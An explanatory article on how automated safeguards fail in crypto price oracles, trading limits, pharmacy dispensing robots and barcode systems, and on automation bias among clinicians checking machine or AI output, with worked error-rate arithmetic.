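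TradeXYZ did have a safeguard. Galaxy Research, part of a crypto company, explains that the platform valued traders' positions at the middle one of three prices:

- the oracle's price
- the oracle's price plus an average of how far the platform's own prices had recently differed from it
- a price taken from the platform's current bids, offers and last trade

Using the middle of three independent prices protects against one wrong price. Here two of the three depended on the oracle, so both fell. The safeguard reduced a 30 percent drop to 18.7 percent, but a trader who has bet ten times their own money loses all of it after a 10 percent fall, and an 18.7 percent fall is enough even at five and a half times. The platform automatically closed the positions of traders whose money was running out (liquidation). Herald Business, a South Korean newspaper, reports about $57.4 million in liquidations.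 Galaxy gives a range of $57 million to $80 million and about 960 accounts.

Neither account mentions a learned model. Nothing in the software had broken, so the harm came from its design. TradeXYZ maintained that the oracle had worked as specified, which Galaxy accepts, and promised a one-off refund of the losses.

Analysts told Herald Business that oracles should ignore a price until enough shares have traded at it, or use an average over time. Galaxy said that adding more oracles would not have helped, since all of them would have read the same trade on Nextrade. But real crashes also begin with a few trades at low prices, so a filter can delay correct prices too. SK Hynix did fall that day, closing down 14.65 percent. A two-minute filter would have kept out the false price, but in a real crash it would let people trade at an outdated price for two minutes. For bets at ten times a trader's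 own money, waiting still looks like the better choice, at least just after the market opens, when very few shares are trading. Nextrade planned its own fix, starting on 14 September, which would automatically switch trading in a share to an auction when its price moves too far.

### Moonwell and the five-day wait

The Moonwell error of February 2026 was easier to recognise but took longer to stop. Moonwell is a blockchain lending service where borrowers leave crypto tokens as security. If the tokens lose too much value, anyone may repay some of the debt and take the tokens.

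On 15 February an update changed how Moonwell priced cbETH, a token that represents a holding of the cryptocurrency ether. The price should have been the amount of ether that one token represents, about 1.12, multiplied by the price of ether in dollars, but the update left out the multiplication. Moonwell then valued the token at $1.12 when its market price was about $2,200, according to TodayOnChain. Automated traders repaid tiny amounts of debt and in return took 1,096 tokens worth $2.44 million.

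According to Rekt's *Moonwell*, the firm Anthias Labs noticed the false price within four minutes and cut the borrowing limit for cbETH to almost nothing. This stopped further borrowing at the false price, but it did not stop the seizures. Correcting the price required a vote and a compulsory delay, which together took five days. MEXC, a crypto exchange, citing Moonwell's repayment plan, reports that the seizures continued until 18 February and that about 181 borrowers lost a total of $2.68 million. Moonwell was also left with $1.78 million of loans that nobody would repay.

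The delay exists to give users time to withdraw their money before a harmful change takes effect, including one that insiders have pushed through. But suspending seizures is much less dangerous than installing a new price, so the rules could let a few trusted people pause seizures for a day while still requiring a vote on any new setting. In a real crash, however, a pause would prevent the lender from selling the security while it was losing value. A simple range check would have avoided the need for either a pause or an emergency price change. The update cut the price of cbETH by more than 99.9 percent in one step, and a rule that rejected any change above 50 percent would have blocked it.

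AI helped write the faulty code. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* traced the error to a change submitted by a Moonwell developer and co-authored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026) classes the case as an AI incident for this reason, while accepting that a human developer could have made the same mistake. The security auditor who had first blamed Claude later took a similar view, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Moonwell had also lost almost $3.7 million through another pricing error in November 2025.

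Moonwell's price came from a fixed formula with a step missing. AzerNEWS's *Crypto exchange suffers loss due to AI* (2026) says AI algorithms set Moonwell's prices, but none of the other accounts supports this.

### What limits cost

A limit can cause a loss by stopping half of a trade. In May 2018 a Citigroup customer wanted to move 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required Citigroup to buy and sell the same number at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff saw that the purchase had failed, split it in two and entered an order for 2 million shares before the close. They did not see in time that the sale had also failed, because their screen listed alerts in order of arrival and did not link the two orders. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the price fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7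 million. A kill switch carries the same risk, since it may stop trading after a firm has bought shares but before it has sold the hedge.

Filters for bad prices can fail too. CF Benchmarks' *CALCULATION FAILURE of TrueFi* (2026) describes an index that excluded any exchange whose price looked wrong. On 16 July 2026, prices differed so much that the index excluded every exchange and had no price. Aave, another crypto lending service, limits how fast the price of certain tokens can rise, to prevent manipulation. Miller (2026), in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations*, reports that mismatched settings in this safeguard made one token appear 2.85 percent too cheap, which forced about $26 million of liquidations.

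A hard block on large orders usually costs little when it stops a genuine order by mistake. Suppose Citigroup's new limit holds up a genuine $4 billion basket for ten minutes, and prices move against the firm by 0.1 percent in that time. The delay costs $4 million, so twelve such delays would match the $48 million the firm lost in 2022. Prices would move in the firm's favour about as often as against it, which brings the average cost closer to zero. The limit is also 69 times the size of the trade the trader had intended. A limit so far above ordinary business should seldom stop a good order, and a firm can check this by counting how often it does.

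Market halts are harder to judge because people change their behaviour when they see one coming. If traders fear being unable to sell once trading halts, they may sell earlier, which brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect. China provided an extreme example in January 2016, when it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5 percent and closed the market for the day after a fall of 7 percent. The market closed early on the rule's first day. Three days later it fell 5 percent within 15 minutes of opening and reached 7 percent almost as soon as trading resumed. The authorities suspended the rule that evening. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show that prices should become more volatile, and a halt more likely, as the threshold gets nearer.

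Trading halts worked better in the United States. The S&P 500 fell by 7 percent on four days in March 2020, and each time trading stopped for 15 minutes and then continued until the close. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market. Its members had helped design the system, so they were not neutral, but the index did not reach the 13 percent threshold on any of the four days. The distance between thresholds probably explains part of the difference between the two countries. When trading resumed in China, a further fall of only 2 percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, it would take a further 6 points to trigger the next halt, which would again have lasted only 15 minutes, so sellers had much less reason to rush.

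## Filling, packaging and dispensing medicines by machine

A dispensing machine has less information to check than a trading program, which receives the size of an order as a number and can reject one that is too large. Each kind of tablet has its own container (a cell, cassette or canister, depending on the machine), and the machine's records show which drug belongs there. When a prescription arrives, the machine releases tablets from the assigned container and a sensor counts them. If somebody has filled the container with another drug, the machine dispenses the right number of the wrong tablets.

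Pharmacies mostly rely on barcodes to prevent this. The barcode on a bottle holds a product number, which the software looks up in a table to find the drug and strength. If these match the container, the technician can fill it. The scan confirms that the label on the bottle is for the right drug, but it can't check what is inside the bottle or verify a second bottle that nobody scanned.

The filling and packing machines in the cases below are rule-based, as far as the published accounts show. Some of the cameras that inspect finished doses use learned models.

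### Two bottles and one scan

A worker at an American pharmacy took two 500-tablet bottles from a shelf to refill a robot's cell with trazodone, an antidepressant, but one bottle held topiramate, an epilepsy drug. The bottles came from the same manufacturer, looked nearly identical and had been standing one behind the other. Both drugs were round, white tablets of about the same size. Pharmacy Times' *Ensure the Safe Use of Automated Dispensing Technology* (2022) explains that the robot's software required only one barcode scan per refill, so the worker could scan the trazodone and pour in both bottles.

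No patient received the wrong drug, because a pharmacist checking a finished vial noticed that it seemed to contain two kinds of tablet. The mixture probably made the error easier to notice, since all the tablets would have matched if both bottles had held topiramate and the cell had been empty.

Another pharmacy took about a month to find its mistake. It had been rearranging its shelves to make room for more machines, and a member of staff picked up bottles of paroxetine, another antidepressant, along with promethazine, an allergy and nausea medicine. Several bottles of paroxetine went into the promethazine cell. The pharmacy had to contact every patient who might have received the wrong tablets, according to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safeguarding the filling process using automated dispensing technology*. The institute adds that most dispensing software requires only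 one scan per refill. A technician adding 500 tablets from bottles of 100 can scan one bottle and pour in the other four without scanning them.

A written rule to scan every bottle doesn't prevent mix-ups by itself. *Robots Can't Beat Risky Practices* (Pharmacy Times, 2012) describes a case in which a patient found two medicines in one vial. The standard procedure was to scan every bottle, but the technician apparently didn't scan the second one. The software could enforce the rule by adding only 500 tablets to its count for each 500-tablet bottle scanned. If a technician poured in 1,000 tablets after one scan, the machine's cell would then hold 500 more than its record showed. A technician could still get around this by scanning the same bottle twice, unless each bottle's barcode includes a unique serial number.

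### Repackaged and returned doses

If a hospital technician loads topiramate into a repackaging machine set up for trazodone, every single-dose package will carry a trazodone barcode, and every later scan, including the nurse's at the bedside, will show trazodone. The only independent evidence is then the tablet itself, usually the letters or numbers stamped on it (the imprint). Not every country requires an imprint. *Comparison of RetinaNet, SSD, and YOLO v3 for real-time pill identification* describes how Chinese hospital pharmacists have to throw away loose pills they can't tell apart, because manufacturers there don't have to mark them.

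A correctly filled package can also end up with the wrong drug in it later. In the 2012 article, a hospital patient who took both fenofibrate, for cholesterol, and nifedipine, for blood pressure, refused a dose of fenofibrate. The nurse accidentally put the tablet into the empty nifedipine package and returned the package to the patient's drawer. It went back to the pharmacy, where staff restocked the robot with it. The barcode was still readable, so the robot dispensed the package as nifedipine for a second patient. That patient's nurse noticed the wrong tablet before giving it.

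When the pharmacy investigated, it found that its packaging logs and stock counts for both drugs were correct. The only clue was a slight tear in the package. The counting rule that would expose an unscanned bottle would not have worked here, because one tablet had left and one had come back.

The hospital could have avoided the problem by refusing all returns, but that would waste many intact doses. Pharmacy Times instead recommends that staff inspect returned packages carefully and never put a loose tablet back into a package. The second rule is safer to rely on because a busy pharmacist can easily miss a small tear.

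### When the product number is wrong

Even a careful scan of the right bottle fails if the manufacturer has printed another medicine's number on it. The UK medicines regulator's *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (MHRA, 2025) covers three products sold by Relonchem. Two were blood pressure tablets that combine losartan with a diuretic but carried the numbers of plain losartan tablets. The third, the antipsychotic risperidone, carried the number of another company's lansoprazole, a drug for stomach acid.

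The numbers include a safeguard, but it only detects misreading. The last digit is a check digit calculated from the other twelve. For one of the losartan numbers, 5055144202617, the calculation is:

- First, third, fifth digit and so on: 5 + 5 + 1 + 4 + 0 + 6 = 21
- The other six, multiplied by three: 3 × (0 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1) = 42
- Total: 63, which needs 7 to reach the next multiple of ten

The last digit is 7, so the scanner accepts the number. A duplicate number passes this test because it is a valid number that belongs to something else.

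A robot that stores sealed packs by product number could file risperidone as lansoprazole and dispense it for a patient with heartburn. The name printed on the carton was correct, so a person reading it could still catch the mistake, which is an advantage of sealed packs over loose tablets.

A pharmacy with a dispensing robot reported the losartan duplicates to the MHRA. Chemist+Druggist's *MHRA issues alert after pharmacy robot spots drug barcode error* credits the robot with the discovery, but the MHRA does not explain how the pharmacy noticed. The robot's records probably disagreed with the carton, and a member of staff looked into it. At a pharmacy where staff pick medicines by reading the carton, the same wrong number could go unnoticed for longer.

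Such errors keep occurring. The MHRA (2025) also warned that some fexofenadine, a hay fever drug, scanned as naratriptan, a migraine drug. In its *Class 4 Medicines Defect Notification* (2026), the MHRA told pharmacies to keep a batch of mirtazapine, an antidepressant, out of their robots because it scanned as bicalutamide, a prostate cancer drug.

In these cases the MHRA left the medicines on sale and advised pharmacies to handle them by hand. Relonchem had permission to sell a further 4,912 packs with the duplicate losartan numbers until the end of November 2025. Zeinab Ardeshir, a British superintendent pharmacist quoted by Chemist+Druggist, wants the MHRA to make an accurate barcode a condition of a medicine's licence, and to treat a wrong one as a labelling error that can lead to a recall. The MHRA's approach avoids withdrawing good tablets and perhaps causing a shortage, but every pharmacy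 that uses a robot has to find the affected batches and remember to handle them by hand. A recall seems excessive for most of these errors. Checking numbers before printing would be much cheaper, since the wrong numbers all belonged to other medicines and a search of one shared list would have found them.

### Errors in multi-dose pouches

A machine that packs pouches needs correctly filled canisters and a correct, current list of each patient's medicines. Dutch pharmacies report more errors arising from the list than from the packing. In *Medication Incidents Related to Automated Dose Dispensing in Community Pharmacies and Hospitals*, Cheung, van den Bemt and colleagues (2014) reviewed 15,113 incidents that staff had reported voluntarily to a national system between January 2012 and February 2013, of which 268 involved multi-dose pouches. Two pharmacists classified each report separately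 and then resolved any disagreements.

| Stage at which the error arose | Community pharmacies | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the prescription and preparing the order | 99 | 10 |
| Filling the pouches | 43 | 11 |
| Changing filled pouches by hand | 19 | 0 |
| Handing the pouches out | 23 | 1 |
| Prescribing, or giving the medicine | 8 | 7 |
| Unknown | 35 | 12 |

These counts are rough. The two pharmacists initially agreed on the stage for only 44 percent of the community reports and 29 percent of the hospital ones, partly because many reports lacked detail. But in the community pharmacies, order entry had so many more reports than filling that it would still rank first even if a moderate number were misclassified.

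Patients most often had too few tablets in a pouch (79 reports) or too many (68), while 24 reports involved a wrong tablet. The harm was mostly slight:

- 114 errors did not reach the patient.
- 105 caused no discomfort.
- 36 caused minimal or mild harm.
- 4 caused serious but temporary harm. One of these patients went to hospital, and another felt groggy and could no longer stand.

The effect of the other nine was unknown, and nobody reported a death or permanent injury. But staff could not update a report after sending it, so any harm that appeared later is missing from the reports.

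The study can't show how risky the pouches are because nobody knew how many the pharmacies had supplied. Reports also miss most errors. Cheung and colleagues found only eight incidents that occurred when someone gave a patient medicine. In an earlier study by van den Bemt and colleagues, researchers watched staff at nursing homes that used the pouches and found 428 errors in 2,025 administrations. Most involved technique, such as crushing a tablet that should stay whole, so better packing would not have prevented them.

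Cheung and colleagues cite a six-month study by Palttala and colleagues, which found that the machines themselves made 70 to 100 dose errors per million. Some tablets fell into the wrong pouch, such as the afternoon pouch instead of the morning one, and the rate varied by machine. Another 150 to 200 medicines per million came out crushed, chipped or split. At that rate, someone who takes eight tablets a day, or about 2,900 a year, would find a damaged one roughly every two years. A broken tablet is often harmless, but if it is a slow-release tablet, the patient may absorb the whole dose at once.

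### Late changes to a prescription

In the Dutch community pharmacies, 55 of the 227 incidents followed a change in the patient's medicines. A pharmacy usually supplies a week or two of pouches at a time, joined in a roll, so a doctor may stop a drug when the patient already has ten days of it at home. The pharmacist can make the change in the next roll or take the current one back and alter each pouch by hand. In ten incidents, staff altering pouches by hand forgot to take a tablet out, in three they forgot to put one in, and in three they removed the wrong one.

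Cheung and colleagues recommend postponing changes where possible and avoiding altering rolls by hand. Postponing works for a vitamin or a small dose adjustment, but a patient who has started bleeding can't wait until next week to stop a blood thinner. For urgent changes, a newly packed roll is safer than an altered one if the supplier can deliver it in time, because its labels will match its contents and the machine's usual inspection will cover it.

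The omission of a patient's medicine in Finland in spring 2023 started with the ordering software. *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine* (Tiirinki and Vuorio, 2026) describes the nearly year-long inquiry by Finland's Safety Investigation Authority. Somebody had paused the patient's medicines in the system, and the long vertical list on the screen didn't make clear which ones were paused. The next order went to the packing unit without one of the medicines. Because the order itself was incomplete, checking the pouches against it would not have revealed the omission.

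Pharmacists surveyed for the inquiry considered the risk especially high when medication changed, when the pouch service started or ended, and when patients visited outpatient clinics. Their answers agree well with the Dutch reports from a decade earlier. The service has also become large and concentrated, with four packing units supplying about 120,000 people in Finland through 586 pharmacies.

Pharmacists catch many faulty orders before packing. In *The Practice Guidelines for Multidose Drug Dispensing Need Revision* (Josendal, Bergmo and Granas, 2021), 11 Norwegian pharmacies recorded problems with these prescriptions for two weeks and found them in 424 of 4,121. The most common problem was an expired prescription, which is easy to notice. It is much harder to notice an order that looks normal but is no longer current. *Factors contributing to medication safety incidents observed by community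 pharmacists* (Lohtaja, Schoultz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Finnish patient whose unclear medication list led to a triple dose of digoxin, a heart drug. If a packing machine receives such a list, it will repeat the dose in every pouch.

### Cameras that inspect the doses

A camera examines the tablets themselves, which a barcode scanner can't do. McKesson's *PACVision EX* photographs each pouch and compares the number, shape, size and colour of the tablets with the prescription. McKesson says AI reduces false alarms. Fujifilm's *PROOFIT 1D* splits the picture of a dose into pictures of single tablets before a pharmacist reviews the result.

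Tablets in a pouch overlap, stand on edge or lie with the imprint facing down. *High Accurate and Explainable Multi-Pill Detection Framework* (2023) notes that earlier studies of pictures with several pills used only pills laid out separately in a well-lit laboratory.

Better measurements exist for vials, which hold many tablets of one drug. *Performance evaluation of a prescription medication image classification model* tested a learned model that names the product in a photograph of a filled vial. When it named a product, the model was right 99.1 percent of the time, or 98.5 percent if every product counts equally. In a separate simulation, people without such help caught between 88.2 and 94.2 percent of wrongly filled prescriptions. The two sets of figures measure different things, so they don't show that the model would do better than a pharmacist in a real pharmacy.

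Most alarms from such a model would be false, as in screening for a rare disease. Suppose a pharmacy fills 10,000 vials, two of them wrongly, and the software raises an alarm whenever the model identifies a product other than the one prescribed. If the model misidentifies 0.9 percent of vials, it will raise about 90 false alarms. Even if it catches both wrong vials, only about one alarm in 46 will be correct.

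False alarms can have causes other than misidentified tablets. In Japan, Ueda, Fukui and colleagues (2022) studied a system that checks medicines by image and weight. Their previous work had found that wrong settings or operating mistakes caused many of its alarms, and that countermeasures reduced them. A pharmacy should therefore sort its alarms by cause before blaming the recognition software.

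A camera that checks only number, shape, size and colour would miss some filling errors. If a pouch contains one topiramate tablet in place of one trazodone tablet, the count is still right and both tablets are round and white, so the camera has to read the imprint to tell them apart. The camera also needs a correct reference picture. If a pharmacy switches to a new brand and photographs a tablet from a wrongly filled canister as the new reference, the camera will approve every pouch filled from that canister. Staff should take the reference tablet from a freshly opened bottle and compare its imprint with the manufacturer's description.

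### How many patients one wrong bottle reaches

Suppose a robot's cell contains 500 correct tablets and a technician adds a 500-tablet bottle of the wrong drug. If the tablets mix evenly, the cell will fill 33 patients' vials of 30 tablets, each with about 15 wrong ones. If they stay in layers, only about 17 patients will get wrong tablets, but nearly all of them will get only the wrong drug.

Take the mixed cell, and suppose that a pharmacist looks at every vial before it leaves. As soon as the pharmacist notices a wrong one, the pharmacy stops using the cell. If the check catches a wrong vial with probability *p*, the first patient receives one with probability 1 − *p*, the second with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The average number of patients reached is the sum of these 33 terms:

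| Chance of catching each wrong vial | Patients reached on average |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 0.1 |
| 50 percent | 1 |
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 0 | 33 |

If each check catches 90 percent of errors, roughly the rate in the simulation, the chance that as many as three patients receive a wrong vial before anyone notices is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Yet the promethazine error lasted about a month. The wrong tablets may have been at the back of the cell for most of that time, and the institute doesn't report how many patients received them. But the calculation is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the checks are independent. Whatever made the mistake hard to see in the first vial will usually make it hard to see in the next. When two drugs look alike, a pharmacy should therefore plan for the lower rows of the table.

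Pouches are different because a packing unit can finish a whole batch before any patient opens one. In the earlier example, 500 wrong tablets at 14 per patient reached 36 people. Suppose technicians at the packing unit thoroughly inspect one roll in 20, chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the 36 faulty rolls is:

1 − 0.95³⁶ = about 84 percent

Finding one faulty roll can protect all 36 patients if the unit holds the batch until checking is finished, but if rolls leave as soon as the machine has packed them, most may have gone before the fault is found. The patients are then the next check. In the Dutch study, patients or their families discovered at least 54 of the 227 community incidents, nearly twice as many as pharmacists were known to have found.

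### A filling and checking procedure

Most of these steps come from recommendations in the two Pharmacy Times articles, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' article and the Dutch study. Checking imprints, checking each new batch and holding finished rolls are additions that follow from the cases and arithmetic above.

1. Fill one container at a time, from one bottle at a time. Bottles meant for different containers can get mixed up after the scan. The pharmacy with the topiramate error now allows only one bottle at a time.
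2. Scan the container and then every bottle, and have the software add only the number of tablets in the bottle scanned. This makes a skipped bottle show up as a wrong count.
3. Use only unopened bottles. Somebody may have poured leftover tablets into an open one, and the tablets may have different expiry dates.
4. Compare the imprint on a few tablets from each bottle with a reference picture. No other step in filling examines the contents.
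5. When a new batch arrives, scan one pack and compare the name on the screen with the name on the carton. This would reveal a number that belongs to another medicine.
6. Discard any returned dose in an open or torn package, because its barcode no longer proves anything about the tablet.
7. Have a second person check each new or changed order for pouches against the prescription, including any medicines that are paused. The packing machine and its camera can only follow the order.
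8. Hold finished rolls until the inspection is complete, so that one discovery can stop the whole batch.
9. Record which bottle went into which container, and when. If a wrong tablet turns up, staff can empty the container and contact everyone it has supplied since the suspect refill.

The extra scanning takes little time. A pharmacy that refills 40 cells a day from four bottles each would make 160 scans instead of 40, which adds ten minutes at five seconds a scan. Checking imprints would take nearly an hour a day at 20 seconds a bottle, so a small pharmacy might reasonably limit it to drugs that resemble another drug in stock or that could badly hurt someone who took them by mistake. Managers also need to watch some refills in person, as Pharmacy Times recommends. With an ordinary barcode, the software's log looks the same whether a technician scanned two bottles or scanned one bottle twice.

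## Human checks that let a machine's error through

Pharmacies, radiology departments and trading desks all rely on a person to check a machine's output and reject errors. To catch an error, that person has to compare the output with something that does not contain the same error, and trust the comparison over the machine. In 2013, both steps failed at one of the best-equipped hospitals in the United States.

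### The overdose at UCSF

Pablo Garcia, a 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease, went to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took 38½ tablets of Septra, a common antibiotic, instead of one. Robert Wachter, the head of hospital medicine at UCSF, interviewed the staff and reconstructed the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

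In Wachter's account, the error began with a unit. The dose for a patient of Garcia's size depends on weight, so the doctor first ordered 5 milligrams per kilogram. Garcia weighed about 38.5 kg, which made the dose roughly 193 mg, but the tablets contained 160 mg. Hospital rules did not let the pharmacist round a dose by more than 5 percent, so he asked the doctor to order 160 mg instead. The doctor typed 160 into a screen that was still set to milligrams per kilogram, and the software multiplied it by Garcia's weight:

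160 mg/kg × 38.5 kg = 6,160 mg = 38.5 tablets of 160 mg

The doctor dismissed the software's warning about the dose. According to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015), the records system had many alerts for dangerous doses, but clinicians often overrode them.

The order then went to the pharmacist, Benjamin Chan. Wachter explains in *The Pharmacist*, a chapter of *The Digital Doctor*, that no order at UCSF could go straight from a doctor to a nurse. Chan also dismissed a warning and approved the order, which showed the number he had asked for, 160.

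In Wachter's description, reproduced on the technology writer Nicholas Carr's blog Rough Type, a packing robot then collected the 38½ tablets and sealed them in barcoded packages, and technicians put them in a bin for the ward. UCSF had installed the robot in 2010 for $7 million, and nobody checked its work. Chan told Wachter that the hospital had dropped the pharmacist's check because the robot was so expensive and so accurate.

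The dose seemed high to the nurse, Brooke Levitt. She was covering an unfamiliar ward, and according to EyeWorld, an eye surgeons' magazine, she had only ever given this drug as a liquid or into a vein. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. Instead she scanned the barcode on the first tablet, and the screen confirmed the dose. She wondered whether Garcia was in a research programme, and gave him the tablets.

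Staff discovered the error when Garcia complained of anxiety, mild confusion and tingling that left him numb all over, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). Hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

| Check | What it compared | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dose warnings | The order with a normal dose | Doctor and pharmacist dismissed them |
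| Pharmacist's approval | The order with what the patient needed | Approved |
| Packing robot | The tablets with the order | They matched |
| Barcode scan | The package with the order | They matched |
| Nurse's judgement | The tablets with what seemed normal | She had doubts, then accepted the scan |

After Chan approved the order, the robot and the scanner could only confirm that the tablets matched it, whatever the dose. Barcode scanning is a good safeguard against giving a patient someone else's medicine. But Levitt doubted whether the order made sense, and the scan could not check that.

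The hospital's investigation found faults well beyond these three people, according to *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015). The ordering software was too complicated, the pharmacy was busy and full of distractions, and the culture may have discouraged staff from questioning their superiors or the computer. The writer, a pseudonymous surgeon, adds that twenty years earlier, most nurses would have balked at giving 38½ tablets of one drug.

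### A nurse with two conflicting records

At UCSF, nothing in writing contradicted the order by the time it reached Levitt. In a Canadian case, the nurse had a correct record but trusted the machine instead. ISMP Canada's *Understanding Human Over-reliance on Technology* (2016) analysed the incident, and its American sister organisation, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, retold it in *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, published in PSQH.

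An elderly patient came into hospital with seizures, and the doctor ordered 300 mg of Dilantin, which prevents them. A member of the pharmacy staff typed "dil" to bring up a list of drugs, was interrupted, and picked diltiazem after returning. Diltiazem lowers blood pressure and slows the heart. The ward's dispensing cabinet therefore offered diltiazem, although the handwritten entry on the nurse's medication record correctly showed Dilantin. The nurse noticed the difference but assumed the cabinet was right and gave the patient diltiazem. By morning the patient had very low blood pressure and a slow heartbeat.

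This is a clear case of automation bias, but the cabinet held no independent information about the patient. It showed what a colleague had typed, so the nurse was choosing between two people's entries, and a second nurse had already checked the handwritten one against the doctor's order. A pharmacy could have prevented this mix-up by requiring four letters instead of three, because "dila" and "dilt" bring up different drugs. It could not prevent every mix-up this way, so nurses also need to know that a mismatch between two records means they should stop and telephone someone.

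PSQH cites a review of health studies in which clinicians replaced their own correct decisions with wrong computer advice in 6 to 11 percent of cases. Experiments with deliberately wrong advice show that the figure can be much higher when the task is hard.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The researchers chose a suggested grade for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

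| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly after a correct suggestion | Graded correctly after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong grade more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study did not compare these results with those of radiologists working alone. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the advice. A wrong grade also does not always change the patient's care, because neighbouring grades can lead to the same next step.

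Another mammography experiment measured missed cancers, which matter more. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer. Eye-tracking showed that they looked directly at the cancers less often and for less time. Reminding radiologists to trust their own judgement is therefore less likely to fix the problem, since they can't judge a spot they have barely looked at.

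Older software had a similar effect. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* describes a study in which readers of ambiguous mammograms took the absence of a computer mark as reassurance that the woman needed no further tests. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that automation bias is reportedly strongest when the machine's advice is that a case is normal. Every day, many hospital departments meet the three conditions in which, according to the same paper, people are least likely to catch a machine's error: a usually reliable system, several tasks at once and the end of a shift.

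These experiments measure what happens when the advice is wrong, and they don't show that radiologists do worse with AI overall. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI support found more cancers than those without it.

### Pharmacists given wrong advice

Pharmacists resisted wrong advice much better in a randomised trial at the University of Michigan. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 pharmacists to compare photographs of filled vials with reference pictures and accept or reject each vial. Each pharmacist checked 100 vials alone and 100 with advice from a machine-learning model. For half the pharmacists, the advice showed only whether the tablets' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the model's confidence.

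The table gives the percentage of correct decisions. Pharmacists working alone had no advice, so one of their figures covers all the wrong vials and the other covers all the right ones.

| Vial and advice | Alone | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, model rejects it | 81.2 | 91.8 | 96.1 |
| Wrong drug, model approves it | 81.2 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| Right drug, model approves it | 94.6 | 99.2 | 94.1 |
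| Right drug, model rejects it | 94.6 | 81.2 | 86.2 |

Lester and colleagues conclude, on thin evidence, that showing pharmacists the model's uncertainty protects them from approving a wrong drug on its bad advice. Each pharmacist saw only two wrong vials that the model had approved, so each group of 15 made 30 decisions about such vials. The 83.3 and 76.7 percent are 25 and 23 of those 30, a difference of two decisions.

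The trial suggests that pharmacists did only slightly worse when the machine wrongly approved a medicine than when they worked alone. The mammography results were very different, probably in large part because of the task. The pharmacists could compare the two pictures side by side in seconds, whereas a radiologist has to find a faint sign of cancer in a complicated image with nothing to compare it against.

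The pharmacists may also have stayed alert because the model made so many errors in the trial. It is normally right about 98.5 percent of the time, but the researchers chose images that lowered this to 79 percent so that every pharmacist would see enough errors. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more of a machine's failures when it failed more often, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. In normal use, a pharmacist would see an error about once in 65 vials and might well watch the model less closely.

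### Why a second check catches less than expected

Suppose a machine is wrong in 1 percent of cases and a person who checks its work misses 10 percent of errors. If the two are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to miss an error because the machine made it, the share of errors that get through is:

1% × 10% = 0.1%

Now suppose the person misses 60 percent of the machine's errors, about as many as the radiologists in the eye-tracking study missed:

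1% × 60% = 0.6%

In a million items, that is 6,000 errors instead of 1,000. Managers can easily make this mistake because they usually know how often staff miss errors in general, while the calculation requires the rate at which staff miss the machine's errors. A department can measure that rate by adding some known wrong outputs to a practice session and counting how many of them the staff catch.

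Adding more people who see the same advice is a poor remedy. If a second person also misses 60 percent of what the first one missed, the rate falls to 0.36 percent, still more than three times the rate with a single independent checker. It would take five such people to do better than one independent checker (0.6⁵ is about 0.08).

A person and a machine can make the same mistakes even when the person doesn't defer to the machine, because some cases are hard for both. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), a later Michigan study with the same kind of model, found that 93 percent of the model's errors confused tablets of the same colour and shape. People mix up these tablets too. A pharmacist who catches nine in ten wrong vials on average will catch fewer of these, so the pharmacist's check isn't fully independent of the model's, even if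 the pharmacist ignores its advice.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

The most direct way to keep a check independent is to have the person decide before seeing the software's result. The software can then show an alert only when the two results differ, prompting a second look. If the software wrongly approves a vial that the person has already rejected, the error gets through only if the person then reverses their decision.

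Kim and colleagues describe two studies that reached opposite results on whether clinicians should make their own diagnosis before seeing an AI's advice. In a study by Yin and colleagues, doctors diagnosed cases more accurately and thought more about the advice when it came after their own first diagnosis. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings first. Those who decided first rarely changed their minds, even when the AI was right.

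Kim and colleagues measured how much 50 pharmacists trusted the model after each vial, on a scale from 0 to 100. An error by the model changed trust by about 16 points on average, and a correct answer changed it by 3. They report that trust fell most when the model challenged a pharmacist who had correctly accepted a vial. The published counts for this comparison do not fit the study's design, though the finding seems plausible. One group has 76 observations, but 50 pharmacists checking 16 such vials each should have produced about 800. The study also did not test whether lower trust led to worse decisions.

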